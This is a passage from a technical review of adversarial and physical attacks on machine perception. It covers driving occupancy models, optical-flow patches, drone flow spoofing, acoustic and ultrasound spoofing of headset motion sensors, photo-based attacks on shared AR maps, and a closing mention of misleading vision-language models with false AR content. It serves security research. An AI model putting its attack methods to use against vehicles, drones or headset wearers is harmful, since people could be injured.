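| False free and false filled cubes in the car's path, within braking distance | Errors that could cause a crash or a needless stop |
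| Separate scores for visible and hidden cubes | Errors that no sensor can contradict |

*SelectOccFlow* (2026) reports RayIoU alongside mIoU. RayIoU traces rays outwards from the car and compares the first surface each ray meets in the prediction and in the ground truth. It measures missing surfaces better than mIoU, which counts all cubes, but it does not measure errors behind the first surface.

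### No direct attacks on driving models so far

Researchers do not appear to have published an attack designed to target a driving occupancy model. *Safety in Embodied AI*, which reviews more than 500 papers, lists attacks on 3D detectors, trackers, depth and pose estimators and mapping systems in its table on spatial perception, but none on occupancy prediction or scene completion. The survey may have missed a few. The field is young; according to *OPUS-V2* (2026), interest in occupancy prediction grew rapidly after Tesla's presentation in 2022.

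Paper titles can be misleading here. *Adversarial Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial" for a training technique in which networks compete, and does not study attacks. *PointCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does, but it attacks models that complete point clouds, which is a different task from labelling the space around a car.

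Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. They attacked UniAD, an end-to-end driving network that includes an occupancy module. Using white-box access to alter image pixels, they raised the average error of the planned path from 1.08 m to as much as 2.55 m.

The main results give only the error of the final path, so they do not show whether the occupancy module failed. Retraining UniAD with noise added at five points in the network reduced the worst error to 1.78 m but raised the error without an attack to 1.28 m. Leaving out the noise between the tracking and motion modules weakened this defence most, so that connection, rather than occupancy, may be UniAD's most fragile point.

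### Misaligned and missing cameras

There is more evidence on accidental faults. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the camera parameters of two occupancy models, BEVDetOcc and ALOcc, then repeated this with versions that use their own method. The method learns corrections to the parameters and trains the network to draw each class in the grid from image regions that show the same class.

| Model | mIoU, no noise | mIoU, noise | Change in mIoU | Change for moving classes | Change in plain IoU |
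|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDetOcc | 37.1% | 25.1% | −32.3% | −49.0% | −8.5% |
| BEVDetOcc, new method | 38.3% | 35.5% | −7.3% | −10.8% | −1.4% |
| ALOcc | 40.1% | 31.3% | −21.9% | −28.6% | −8.4% |
| ALOcc, new method | 40.9% | 39.6% | −3.3% | −4.8% | −1.0% |

(The changes are relative to the score without noise.)

Scores for moving classes, such as cars and pedestrians, drop the most because these objects are narrow. If a camera is off by one degree, an object 30 m away shifts sideways by 0.52 m, more than one cube. If a predicted pedestrian is two cubes wide and shifts by one cube, only 10 of its 20 cubes overlap the true position. The prediction and the label together cover 30 cubes, so the IoU is 10/30, or 33%. The same shift hardly affects the score for a wide road.

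But the pedestrian is still in the grid, 0.4 m from the right place, and the car would probably still brake. A 49% drop in IoU therefore does not mean that half of all road users disappeared. IoU can fall sharply when an object is slightly displaced and barely change when a person is missing.

The noise was also present during training, so the models could adapt to it. Someone who knocks a camera out of alignment on a finished car instead introduces a constant error that the model may never have encountered. The test shows that occupancy models depend heavily on correct camera parameters, but it does not measure what an attacker could achieve.

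Training with noisy calibration parameters may be enough to make a model robust to calibration errors in some cases. *OneOcc* (2025), which concerns legged robots with a panoramic camera, retrained its model with 5% calibration noise. The model's mIoU then stayed between 22.8% and 23.0% at noise levels from 1% to 5%.

Errors in the estimates of a vehicle's past positions can affect occupancy prediction much less than errors in its camera parameters. In *Progressive Gaussian Transformer with Anisotropy-aware Sampling for Open Vocabulary Occupancy Prediction* (2025), noise in the positions used to combine earlier frames lowered mIoU only from 15.15% to 15.12%. The paper suggests that when the error is large, the model fails to retrieve the old features, so they cannot distort its predictions.

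Losing a whole camera is closer to what an attacker with a bright light or a piece of tape could cause. *M²-Occ* (2026) reports that removing the rear camera lowered the mIoU of TPVFormer, an established occupancy model, from 47.8% to 40.7%. The paper's method, which reconstructs the missing features, achieved 43.5% without that camera. However, it also raised the score with all cameras to 50.3%, so removing the rear camera still lowered mIoU by 6.8 points, compared with 7.1 for TPVFormer.

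### Errors that outlast their cause

Some newer models use a series of occupancy grids to forecast the next few seconds. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with 21 kinds of corruption, including fog, failed cameras, missing LiDAR beams and holes cut directly into the grids. Each model receives the current grid and four earlier ones at half-second intervals, then forecasts the next three seconds.

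One of its tests corrupts only the earlier grids and leaves the current one correct, as if a fault had just ended. This matters for security because a brief attack could affect forecasts for up to two seconds afterwards. Across the tests, the effect of an error depended on when it entered the sequence, and different models were sensitive to errors at different moments. A model's accuracy on clean data was not enough to predict its robustness.

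The forecasts were also noticeably worse when they started from a model's predicted grids instead of the true ones, even with undamaged sensor data. The system therefore makes errors even before an attack.

### Confidence as a warning

If a model's confidence scores reliably identified doubtful cubes, a planner could slow down near them. Researchers measure the reliability of these scores with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Wang and colleagues found in *RELIOCC* that confidence scores are much less reliable for camera models than for LiDAR models. For predictions of whether a cube is filled, the calibration error was 4.9% to 6.5% for five camera models and 0.7% to 1.6% for four LiDAR models.

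*VoxSAOR* tries to improve camera models by training them on features altered to resemble those of ambiguous regions, such as the edges of objects. Calibration error fell from 22.1% to 19.7% for CGFormer, but only from 16.3% to 16.2% for VoxDet and from 23.1% to 23.0% for SGN.

SGN appears in both studies, with an error of 5% to 6% in *RELIOCC* and 23% in *VoxSAOR*. The versions differ slightly, but the main reason for the gap is probably that *VoxSAOR* calculates the error separately for empty and filled cubes and then averages the two, which keeps the many easy empty cubes from dominating the result. The higher figure is more relevant to planning, which depends on how far the model can be trusted about obstacles.

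*VoxSAOR* did not test its confidence estimates under attack. Ambiguity from poor visibility often lowers a model's confidence, but an attacker can optimise a pattern to produce an error with high confidence. A planner that slows down only when confidence is low would not slow down for such an error.

### Attacks that might carry over

Occupancy models share parts with systems that researchers have attacked successfully. BEVDetOcc is an occupancy version of BEVDet, which is vulnerable to both adversarial objects and road posters. *The Meeseeks Mesh* (2025) describes another adversarial object, which causes errors in bird's-eye-view detectors when placed beside a vehicle without touching it.

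An attacker could plausibly target the depth estimation step, since patches and tampered lenses can shift estimated depth. When Chen and colleagues replaced BEVDetOcc's depth estimates with LiDAR measurements, its mIoU rose from 37.1% to 44.5%. Ordinary depth errors therefore already lower the model's mIoU by more than seven percentage points, and an attack that enlarges them would probably lower it further.

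It is uncertain how far attacks carry over between models with different outputs. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) altered images to remove road boundaries from a mapping model's output. The same images shifted the path planned by VAD, a separate driving model, by an average of 0.54 m. *Off the Rails* (2026) found much less transfer. It designed one pixel pattern for each of four driving planners and tested each pattern on the other three. The patterns had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and some effect on planners from the same family.

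BEVDet and BEVDetOcc are closely related, so an attack on one may well work on the other, but it is much less likely to work on an occupancy model with a different design. A simple, direct test would be to run the attacked images from a BEVDet study through BEVDetOcc and count the pedestrians whose cubes become empty.

The inference is simpler for LiDAR-based models. If an attacker's laser pulses remove a pedestrian from the scan, the occupancy model receives no points where the pedestrian is and must fill the gap based on the surroundings, which are mostly empty road.

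### Obstacles of unknown class

The main security argument for occupancy models is that they let a vehicle avoid an obstacle without recognising it. A detector may miss an overturned trailer or a deliberately misshapen object because the object resembles none of the detector's classes. An occupancy model can mark the space as filled even if it gets the class wrong.

Chen and colleagues' noise test offers some support. BEVDetOcc's mIoU fell by 32.3% but its plain IoU by only 8.5%, so the noise damaged the class labels much more than the distinction between filled and empty space. However, plain IoU mostly measures large surfaces. In SemanticKITTI, roads, pavements, buildings, vegetation and terrain make up about nine-tenths of the filled cubes, and a model could get those right but still miss a strange object in the lane.

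*Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that existing models are vulnerable to objects unlike those in their training data and may miss them. The usual datasets contain too few such objects to test this, so the paper adds artificial ones. In *SelectOccFlow*'s comparison, TPVFormer scored 7.2% on the catch-all class "others", compared with an average of 27.8%. This is only weak evidence that the model missed obstacles, because it may have marked their cubes as filled but given them another label.

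However, a planner that brakes for anything solid cannot dismiss a false obstacle just because it doesn't look like a car or a person. For example, a LiDAR-based occupancy model would probably mark the cubes in Sato and colleagues' false wall as filled.

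## Optical flow: attacks on estimated motion

Occupancy models estimate where things are, while optical flow estimates how they are moving. An attacker can make a flow network match the wrong pixels, or move something in view so that correct matches lead to a wrong conclusion.

### How a network matches pixels

Flow methods traditionally assume that a point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. If I is brightness and a point at (x, y) moves by (u, v), then

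I(x, y, t) ≈ I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

Many pixels have the same brightness, so a network describes each pixel by features of the area around it. In most designs, a correlation layer then scores how similar these features are to those at possible destinations in the second frame. Later layers turn the scores into flow, using neighbouring pixels where the match is unclear.

Repeated patterns make matching difficult. A picket fence that has moved by exactly one picket looks the same through a small hole as one that has not moved. This is a form of the aperture problem. The same ambiguity affects a network if its receptive field, the area of the image that influences each feature, is too small.

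### Where machines use flow

| Use | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stabilisation | Measures how the ground moves in a downward camera's image | In consumer drones |
| Odometry | Calculates the vehicle's own motion from flow across the image | In drone autopilots; proposed for cars |
| Time to contact | Measures how fast an object's image grows | Proposed for obstacle avoidance |
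| Moving-object segmentation | Subtracts the flow that the camera's own motion causes and looks at what remains | Proposed for tracking and surveillance |

Papers on flow attacks often mention self-driving cars but do not identify a production car that depends on a flow network. The abstract of *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) lists self-driving cars among the uses of flow, but the introduction says only that flow networks "could become an important component" of them.

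### Time to contact

An object of height H at distance Z has an image of size s = fH/Z. If the distance shrinks at speed v, the image grows at a rate of fHv/Z². Dividing size by growth rate cancels the focal length and the object's height:

time to contact = s / (growth rate) = Z / v

An object 40 pixels wide and growing by 60 pixels a second is 0.67 seconds away. If an attack halves the estimated growth to 30 pixels a second, the estimated time doubles to 1.33 seconds.

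A car travelling at 60 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² must start braking 1.19 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. If it estimates the time to contact at twice the true value, it starts braking with 0.6 seconds left and hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h.

Even a tiny error in the flow can be dangerous. At 30 frames a second, the object in the example grows by two pixels per frame, one at each edge, so an error of half a pixel at each edge is enough to halve the growth. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues, 2026) uses a common error rate that counts any flow estimate within three pixels of the truth as correct, so a network could make this error and still get a perfect score. However, a ten-pixel error that shifts both edges equally does not affect the growth. Average flow errors therefore measure how much an attack disturbs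 a network, but not how wrong the time to contact would be.

### A small patch and a large error

Ranjan and colleagues were the first to attack flow networks with adversarial patches. They had white-box access and optimised each patch to reverse the direction of the estimated flow. In the main test, they pasted the patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen. One patch that covered 0.53% of the image disturbed the flow in about half of the image.

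The worst affected networks were encoder-decoders, which compress the images into a small set of features and then expand these into a flow field. Pyramid networks, which estimate large movements on a shrunken image and refine them at higher resolutions, were hardly affected. Two classical methods that do not use neural networks were also hardly affected. A patch designed against two other networks raised the average error of FlowNetC, an encoder-decoder, from 14.6 to 86.1 pixels, but the error of LDOF, a classical method, stayed at 9.2 pixels.

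A printed version of the patch also disturbed two networks when filmed by a real camera, and the effect disappeared when a person covered the patch. Ranjan and colleagues give no error figures for this demonstration, which did not involve a vehicle.

The 2019 study suggested that the encoder-decoder design may be responsible for the vulnerability. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a counterexample in FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder without a correlation layer. The table gives average errors in pixels on KITTI driving images, with a patch covering 2.1% of the image. The 2019 study placed the patch at random, while the 2021 study reports the error at the worst position.

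| Network | Design | 2019: no patch | 2019: patch | 2021: no patch | 2021: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder with correlation layer | 14.6 | 82.4 | 11.5 | 52.7 |
| FlowNet2 | Several encoder-decoders combined | 11.9 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| FlowNetS | Encoder-decoder without correlation layer | | | 14.3 | 17.4 |
| SpyNet | Pyramid | 20.3 | 21.2 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| PWC-Net | Pyramid with correlation layer | 11.0 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 18.1 |
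| RAFT | Compares all pixels, then refines repeatedly | | | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Part of the original effect arose because the 2019 study scaled its input images differently from those used to train FlowNetC and FlowNet2. When Schrodi and colleagues corrected the scaling, FlowNet2's error under attack fell from 27.6 to 12.4 pixels, but FlowNetC remained highly vulnerable.

To find the cause, they replaced the outputs of individual parts of FlowNetC with those from an image without the adversarial patch. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, but replacing the output of a path that bypasses this layer did not help. At the correlation layer, FlowNetC's features have a receptive field only 31 pixels wide, compared with 106 for RAFT and 631 for PWC-Net. The patches contained repeated patterns, so FlowNetC found many equally good matches inside the patch, and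 its later layers spread the resulting errors across the image. A simple hand-drawn repeating pattern, made without optimisation, had a similar effect.

The remedy was to add layers that widen the receptive field to 103 pixels. The resulting network, Robust FlowNetC, also used RAFT's training procedure. Its error was 13.1 pixels with the hand-drawn patch in the worst position, compared with 46.1 for the original. Conversely, giving RAFT the early layers of FlowNetC and removing RAFT's separate context encoder raised its worst-case error from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels, which is strong evidence that the early layers matter.

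A wide receptive field reduces the problem but does not remove it. Every network in the study did somewhat worse when the patch was in its most damaging position, often near fast-moving objects. Schrodi and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit in a physical attack, because that position changes with the scene.

### Defences that damage the image

*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two separate defences could help. Both look for areas with unusually strong contrast. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) darkens these areas, and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) fills them in from their surroundings. The researchers also designed adaptive patches that take each defence into account.

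The table gives the results for LGS in pixels. The last three columns show how far a patch changed the estimated flow outside its own area.

| Network | Error without patch: no defence | Error without patch: LGS | Plain patch: no defence | Plain patch: LGS | Adaptive patch: LGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 |
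| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

LGS helped only FlowNetC, and an adaptive patch undid much of that benefit. ILP did worse on FlowNetC, where an adaptive patch changed the flow by 55.26 pixels. Both defences increased the effect of every patch on the other six networks. They also more than doubled the errors of the three most accurate networks on ordinary images.

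The defences did this because real scenes also contain strong contrast, for example at the edges of cars and road markings, and flow networks need those details. A high-contrast patch can cause the defence to focus on the patch, which changes what it removes elsewhere. A plain checkerboard changed RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS.

However, these figures measure how much the estimated flow changes under attack, not its error. In one of the study's examples, LGS had already damaged the estimate around a real car before the attack. The patch then drew LGS away from the car, and the flow there became more accurate. LGS and ILP are therefore poor choices for modern flow networks, but this is weak evidence against defences that leave the rest of the image unchanged.

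### Faint pixel changes and falling snow

An attacker who can alter the whole image has much more control. Schrodi and colleagues changed pixels faintly to make networks output any flow field they chose, including one shaped like the number 42. This required the model's weights and the actual images. A single faint pattern designed to work on any image had little effect.

Researchers mainly use such attacks to compare networks. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) ranks flow methods by both accuracy and resistance to a full-image attack. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses an attack that changes only the first of the two frames. A network that resists that attack may still fail against a printed patch.

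In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) optimised the appearance and position of simulated snowflakes, rain streaks and fog to disrupt motion estimates. Networks that had resisted faint pixel changes were particularly vulnerable. Weather seems a more realistic source of disturbance, but nobody can choose where each snowflake falls, so this attacker also needs access to the images. Training with ordinary simulated weather made the networks more robust with little extra overhead.

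Ordinary weather can greatly disrupt flow estimates without an attacker. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applied 20 kinds of corruption to computer-generated scenes and measured how much the output of nine flow models changed. Rain changed it by 9 to 64 pixels on average and snow by 4 to 40, while altered brightness changed it by less than 3. Some of this change may be correct, since raindrops do move across the image. The more accurate models tended to confine the change to the area around the drops.

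The results differ somewhat on real footage. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) added 24 kinds of simulated corruption to driving and action-camera recordings and tested 33 model variants. Losing local detail, through heavy image compression or droplets on the lens, degraded the flow estimates more than fog or altered colours did. Anyone who can reach a camera can splash it, so this finding is more relevant to physical attacks than a model's resistance to optimised snow is.

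Newer models are not necessarily safer. Reijalt and colleagues tested models on 8,204 pairs of real frames. Models that beat RAFT on the standard benchmarks often did no better than RAFT on real video, and sometimes did worse. In some of the pairs, only the lighting changes and nothing moves, so the correct flow is zero everywhere. Performance on these pairs was one of the best predictors of accuracy on other real video.

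### Infrared lights on a moving object

A physical attacker can control lighting. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attached infrared lights to a moving plate and varied their brightness between frames, which violates the assumption that a point keeps its brightness. They aimed to hide the plate's motion from RAFT and PWC-Net. A camera without an infrared filter records the light, which people cannot see.

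The reported scores make the attack look more effective than it is. The main measure is "invisibility", which reaches 1 when the flow field is completely blank. In one comparison, RAFT scored 0.92 under attack and 0.82 without one. The score under attack fell from 0.93 when the plate moved at 6 cm/s to 0.84 at 33 cm/s, which is about a quarter of walking speed. The paper does not give scores without an attack at each speed, so it is unclear how much the attack raised the score at the highest speed.

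The camera was 30 to 120 cm from the plate, and the tests did not involve a vehicle. Car cameras usually have infrared filters, so the attack is more plausible against a surveillance camera designed to work in the dark. The paper's examples include a thief who wants to avoid detection.

### Misleading a drone about its own movement

A drone with a downward camera can be fooled even if its flow estimate is correct. The University of Padua's *Drones security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the software assumes the ground is stationary. If the image of the ground moves, the software concludes that the drone has drifted and corrects its position. For a drone at height h, the estimated speed is

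speed = h × (image movement in pixels per second) / f

For a drone hovering at 2 m whose camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, image movement of 100 pixels per second implies a drift of 0.4 m/s. If an attacker makes the visible ground pattern move at that rate, the drone will move to correct a drift that did not occur.

In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated an attack of this type on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. By changing the camera's view, they could influence the drones' movement without touching the software. The attack targeted Lucas-Kanade, a classical flow method. Classical methods withstood the 2019 patches, but that robustness does not help when the movement in the image is real and the system misinterprets it.

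A related attack works on drones that navigate with a forward camera. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks ...*, projected a moving pattern in front of a stationary camera. The navigation software, which tracks distinctive points instead of using a flow network, estimated that the camera had moved by up to 252 m in 30 seconds. In a simulated flight, a drone using this software deviated about 70 m in altitude. The attacker must know the route, and the drone must come close to the projection. In simulation, the effect usually weakened when the screen filled less than about half the camera's view.

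Davidson and colleagues propose a defence based on RANSAC, a method that looks for the motion that fits most tracked points and ignores the other points. This should work if the attacker controls only a small part of the view. If the false pattern covers most of the ground in view, points on the real ground become the minority, and the method may discard them.

The drone then needs another sensor to detect the conflict. Accelerometers can reveal a sudden false movement, but a slow one is harder to catch without satellite positioning. *Fusion of optical flow measurements into the Navigation EKF* describes a test in which autopilot developers switched off GPS and the airspeed sensor on a small plane. The position estimate, which then relied mainly on flow and a compass, drifted 500 m in five minutes, about 1.7 m/s. On such a flight, a false movement slower than that could pass for ordinary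 drift.

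## Headsets: attacks on tracking, depth and what the user sees

An attack on a headset causes physical harm mainly through the wearer, who walks, reaches or cuts according to what the headset displays. The headset has no motors that an attacker could misdirect, unlike a drone, which flies off course when it misjudges its own movement.

### How headsets differ from cars

People mostly use headsets indoors, so a stranger has fewer chances to get near one than near a car on a public road. But an attacker has more ways to reach a headset through software than a car, because one headset runs apps from many developers, and some of those apps can draw in the same view. Several people can also share an AR experience, such as a game or a building plan, if their devices use a common map, and other users may be able to add to that map.

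The wearer can notice that something looks wrong and take the headset off. But a VR headset hides the real room, and many mixed-reality headsets show it only as passthrough (live video from the outward-facing cameras), so everything the wearer sees has gone through software.

The main harms are collisions with real objects, nausea, hazards hidden behind virtual objects, and wrong instructions during surgery, repairs or driving. In *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (2018), Baldassi, Kohno and colleagues added seizures from flickering images, lasting changes in colour perception, and moving images that distract someone from a delicate task. They stressed that no such attacks had yet occurred. Later experiments have measured some of these harms, but in volunteers doing simple tasks, not in surgeons, technicians or drivers at work.

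The table applies the six parts of a threat model to three kinds of attacker.

| Part | Acts on the sensors | Acts through a shared map | Acts through displayed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Correct position of the head and hands | Virtual objects in the right places; private content | The wearer's understanding of the surroundings |
| Harm | Collision, nausea | Wrong instructions, leaked information | Hidden hazards, wrong decisions |
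| Access | Within a few metres of the headset | An ordinary user account | An app on the victim's headset |
| Knowledge | Has practised on the same model | Has photographs of the place | Knows what the victim's other apps do |
| Aim | Move the virtual world relative to the room | Place or read content without being there | Make the wearer believe something false |
| Trusted | Software and cameras | The map company's servers | Sensors and operating system |

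### Sound that disturbs motion sensors

A headset's motion sensors detect acceleration or rotation from the movement of tiny masses on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes these masses vibrate, so the sensor reports movement that did not happen. Because the sensor takes readings only at intervals, a fast vibration can look like a slow or constant push, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. Researchers used this effect to crash drones in 2015.

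In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack also works on headsets, where cameras should help correct the error. They began with simulations on ORB-SLAM3, an open-source program that tracks a camera while mapping its surroundings. They recorded a ten-second walk of about 4 m and added a constant false acceleration to the motion data. An error of 2.1 m/s² put the final position about 1.1 m off. Without correction, the same error would have added up to ½ × 2.1 × 10² = 105 m, so the camera images helped the software remove about 99% of it.

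When the false acceleration exceeded about 6 m/s², the motion data no longer matched the images. ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking, started a new map and reset its position to the origin, which Huang and colleagues call "snapback". Virtual objects then appear where they would be if the wearer had never left the starting point.

ILLIXR, an open research system by Huzaifa and colleagues, failed differently. Its tracking software does not reset when it loses its position. A false acceleration of 2 m/s² made the estimated position drift without limit, and virtual objects flew out of view. Some brief disturbances had no visible effect at first but caused a rapidly growing error after they ended. The two systems processed different recordings, so these results do not show which one tolerates more interference.

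The physical tests used a HoloLens 2 on a remote-controlled toy car, with a speaker 5 to 10 cm away. Snapback occurred in more than 90% of trials when the headset was moving, but the researchers saw no effect when it stood still. They also built demonstration apps in which the sound made a virtual wall follow the headset and block the view, or made a virtual keyboard drift while someone tried to type.

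The attack stopped working at about half the speaker's full volume. If the volume setting is proportional to sound pressure, doubling the distance has the same effect as halving the volume, so this speaker would work only up to 10 or 20 cm away. A more powerful speaker would reach farther. The sound was audible, although loud music partly masked it. The same study found no clear response from the motion sensors of a Meta Quest 3.

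### Walking past a virtual boundary

In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result for the Quest 3, using ultrasound to disturb its position estimate in 15 of 20 trials. The attack worked in 68 of 80 trials across four headsets (two Quest 2s with different software, a PICO 4 Pro and the Quest 3), and from up to 2.2 m away in tests on a Quest 2.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues found that only a very narrow range of frequencies worked on the Quest 2, and a less detailed search could miss it. They also used more specialised equipment and looked at the headset's estimated position instead of the raw sensor readings. It is therefore too early to treat the Quest 3 as immune.

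The most serious effect is on the virtual safety boundary, which shifts when the position estimate drifts. If the estimate drifts backwards, the boundary moves forward and the headset warns the user too late.

The size of the effect follows from the speeds involved. Suppose the boundary is 2.25 m away and moves forward at 0.25 m/s, a typical rate in the study, while the user walks towards it at 1.35 m/s. They reach it after t seconds, where

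1.35 t = 2.25 + 0.25 t

This gives t = 2.05 s, by which time the boundary has moved 0.51 m. In 15 walking trials, people went 0.60 m past the real boundary on average. The researchers marked a danger zone on an open floor instead of using a wall, so nobody hit anything.

People are poor at noticing such a shift. In a separate software simulation, ten volunteers knew to report anything odd, but only one had noticed when the virtual room moved past them at 80% of their real walking speed.

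An attack on a hand controller had larger effects but would be harder to hide. Volunteers used a PICO controller to steer a robot arm, and ultrasound shifted the arm by 0.63 m on average in 15 trials. In another test, two of ten people noticed a 9 cm offset between their real and virtual hands. To go unnoticed, an attacker would therefore have to keep the shift much smaller, though a few centimetres could be enough to cause injury in remote surgery.

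Jiang and colleagues also used a magnetic coil close to the headset to disturb the sensor that measures the distance between its two displays. The picture shook, and 15 participants rated their dizziness at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study includes no rating from the same people without the attack, so some of the dizziness may have come from wearing the headset.

### What a 5 cm error looks like

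Not every attack has to move the virtual world by half a metre. AR apps attach virtual objects to anchors, fixed points in the room, and the alignment between virtual and real objects is called registration. If an anchor 2 m away shifts sideways by 5 cm, its direction changes by

arctan(0.05 / 2) = 1.4°

A sideways shift of 5 cm changes the direction of an object at arm's length (0.5 m) by 5.7°, as seen by the wearer. A shift directly towards or away from the wearer changes the object's apparent distance but not its direction. If the whole map rotates by 1.4° around the wearer, an object 2 m away moves by 5 cm, and one 10 m away moves by 25 cm.

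*XR Reality Check* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately five commercial devices track their own position without an attack. One person wore up to three devices at once, two of them on dummy heads above a helmet, while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The tests included turning, sidestepping and walking at two speeds, in a room with either patterned or bare walls.

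| Device | Average position error | The same error as an angle at 2 m | Error over each 10 cm of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | 3.6 cm | 1.0° | 0.5 cm |
| Meta Quest 3 | 4.5 cm | 1.3° | 0.8 cm |
| Magic Leap 2 | 6.1 cm | 1.7° | 0.9 cm |
| XReal Air 2 Ultra | 8.4 cm | 2.4° | 1.3 cm |
| HoloLens 2 | 9.1 cm | 2.6° | 1.4 cm |

A 5 cm shift is smaller than the average error of three of these devices and only slightly larger than that of the Quest 3. A wearer would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack, and an alarm sensitive enough to detect the shift would often go off by mistake. The shift is harmless for some tasks, such as labelling rooms, but a drilling guide that is off by 5 cm could lead the wearer to drill into a pipe.

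The comparison is approximate, because Hu and colleagues measured the headset's position, not an anchor's. Their averages also include measurements taken at jogging speed and with bare walls, so errors should be smaller for someone working slowly in a furnished room. But the 60 cm in the boundary experiment is more than six times the average error of the least accurate device.

Bare walls affected some devices far more than others. During fast movement around a central object, they raised the tracking error of the XReal glasses from 9.1 to 18.2 cm, but that of the Vision Pro only from 5.0 to 5.2 cm. Someone who furnishes a room could therefore make tracking worse without any electronics, although the study did not test deliberate interference.

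### False locations in shared maps

Two people can see the same virtual object on the same table only if their devices agree on where the table is. Typically, the first device uploads images of the place, and a server stores their visual features with the object's position. When a second device sends similar images, the server returns the object. The server has to accept images taken from different angles and in different lighting, and it usually can't check that the camera was really there.

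In *That Doesn't Go There* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024), Slocum, Zhang and colleagues used photographs to exploit this. Their attacker is an ordinary user with an unmodified app. In a read attack, the attacker points a phone at a picture of someone's office and receives the private virtual notes left there. In a write attack, the attacker uses a picture of a location to place a virtual object there without visiting it.

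They tested both on Google's Cloud Anchors, a service for small shared spaces, in six indoor and outdoor scenes. In half the trials, they added or changed objects so that the picture no longer matched the real scene exactly. The table gives the totals.

| Attack | Matching scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Read an object from a picture | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Place an object using a picture | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
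| Place an object, with a visual trigger at the real location | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

The trigger was a simple marked object that appeared both during the attacker's upload and later in front of the victim. It made the attack more reliable but gave the attacker only partial control over who was affected, because victims still saw the false object about half the time when the trigger was absent. Results varied greatly between scenes. With a matching picture and no trigger, the attacker succeeded in placing an object in all 16 trials at an outdoor barbecue but only once in a garden, where honest users also had trouble placing objects.

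Google's Geospatial service covers much larger areas, using Street View images and satellite positioning. The attacker therefore also had to fake the phone's location, which an ordinary app can do. The researchers could read all 23 test objects remotely at the best viewing distance.

The researchers uploaded 15 image sequences with false coordinates to Mapillary, a street map owned by Meta that anyone can contribute to, and the service accepted all of them. It also accepted a stop sign they had edited into photographs. To show a possible consequence, they swapped the locations of two scenes so that a "dig safe" sign appeared beside an underground gas line. Mapillary had no public AR viewer, so they built their own to display the result. The experiment shows that false data could enter the map, but not that a commercial AR app would have displayed it.

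All these attacks used phones. Headsets that rely on the same services would receive the same false data, but depth sensors could make the attack harder because they can reveal that a photograph or screen is flat. Slocum and colleagues trained a network to compare colour and depth images from a HoloLens 2 and decide whether the user was really at the scene. It had 80% recall and 84% precision on three new scenes. With that many errors, a service would either reject many honest users or let many false requests through.

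A map company can also restrict who may contribute, which would stop most write attacks but would give up the advantage of crowdsourcing. Read attacks would still be possible, since they need only the access every user has.

### When the sensors work and the content is false

An attacker may not need to disturb perception. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the cameras and tracking work correctly, that the operating system correctly combines the output of different apps, that cloud services are trustworthy, and that the user is honest. It also assumes that each app runs in a sandbox, so it can't alter another app's content or read its memory.

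The attacker controls one ordinary app. The app can draw any text or object in its own layer, at any place and time, and can see the combined view if the platform allows it. For example, it could place an arrow pointing left beside another app's instruction to turn right.

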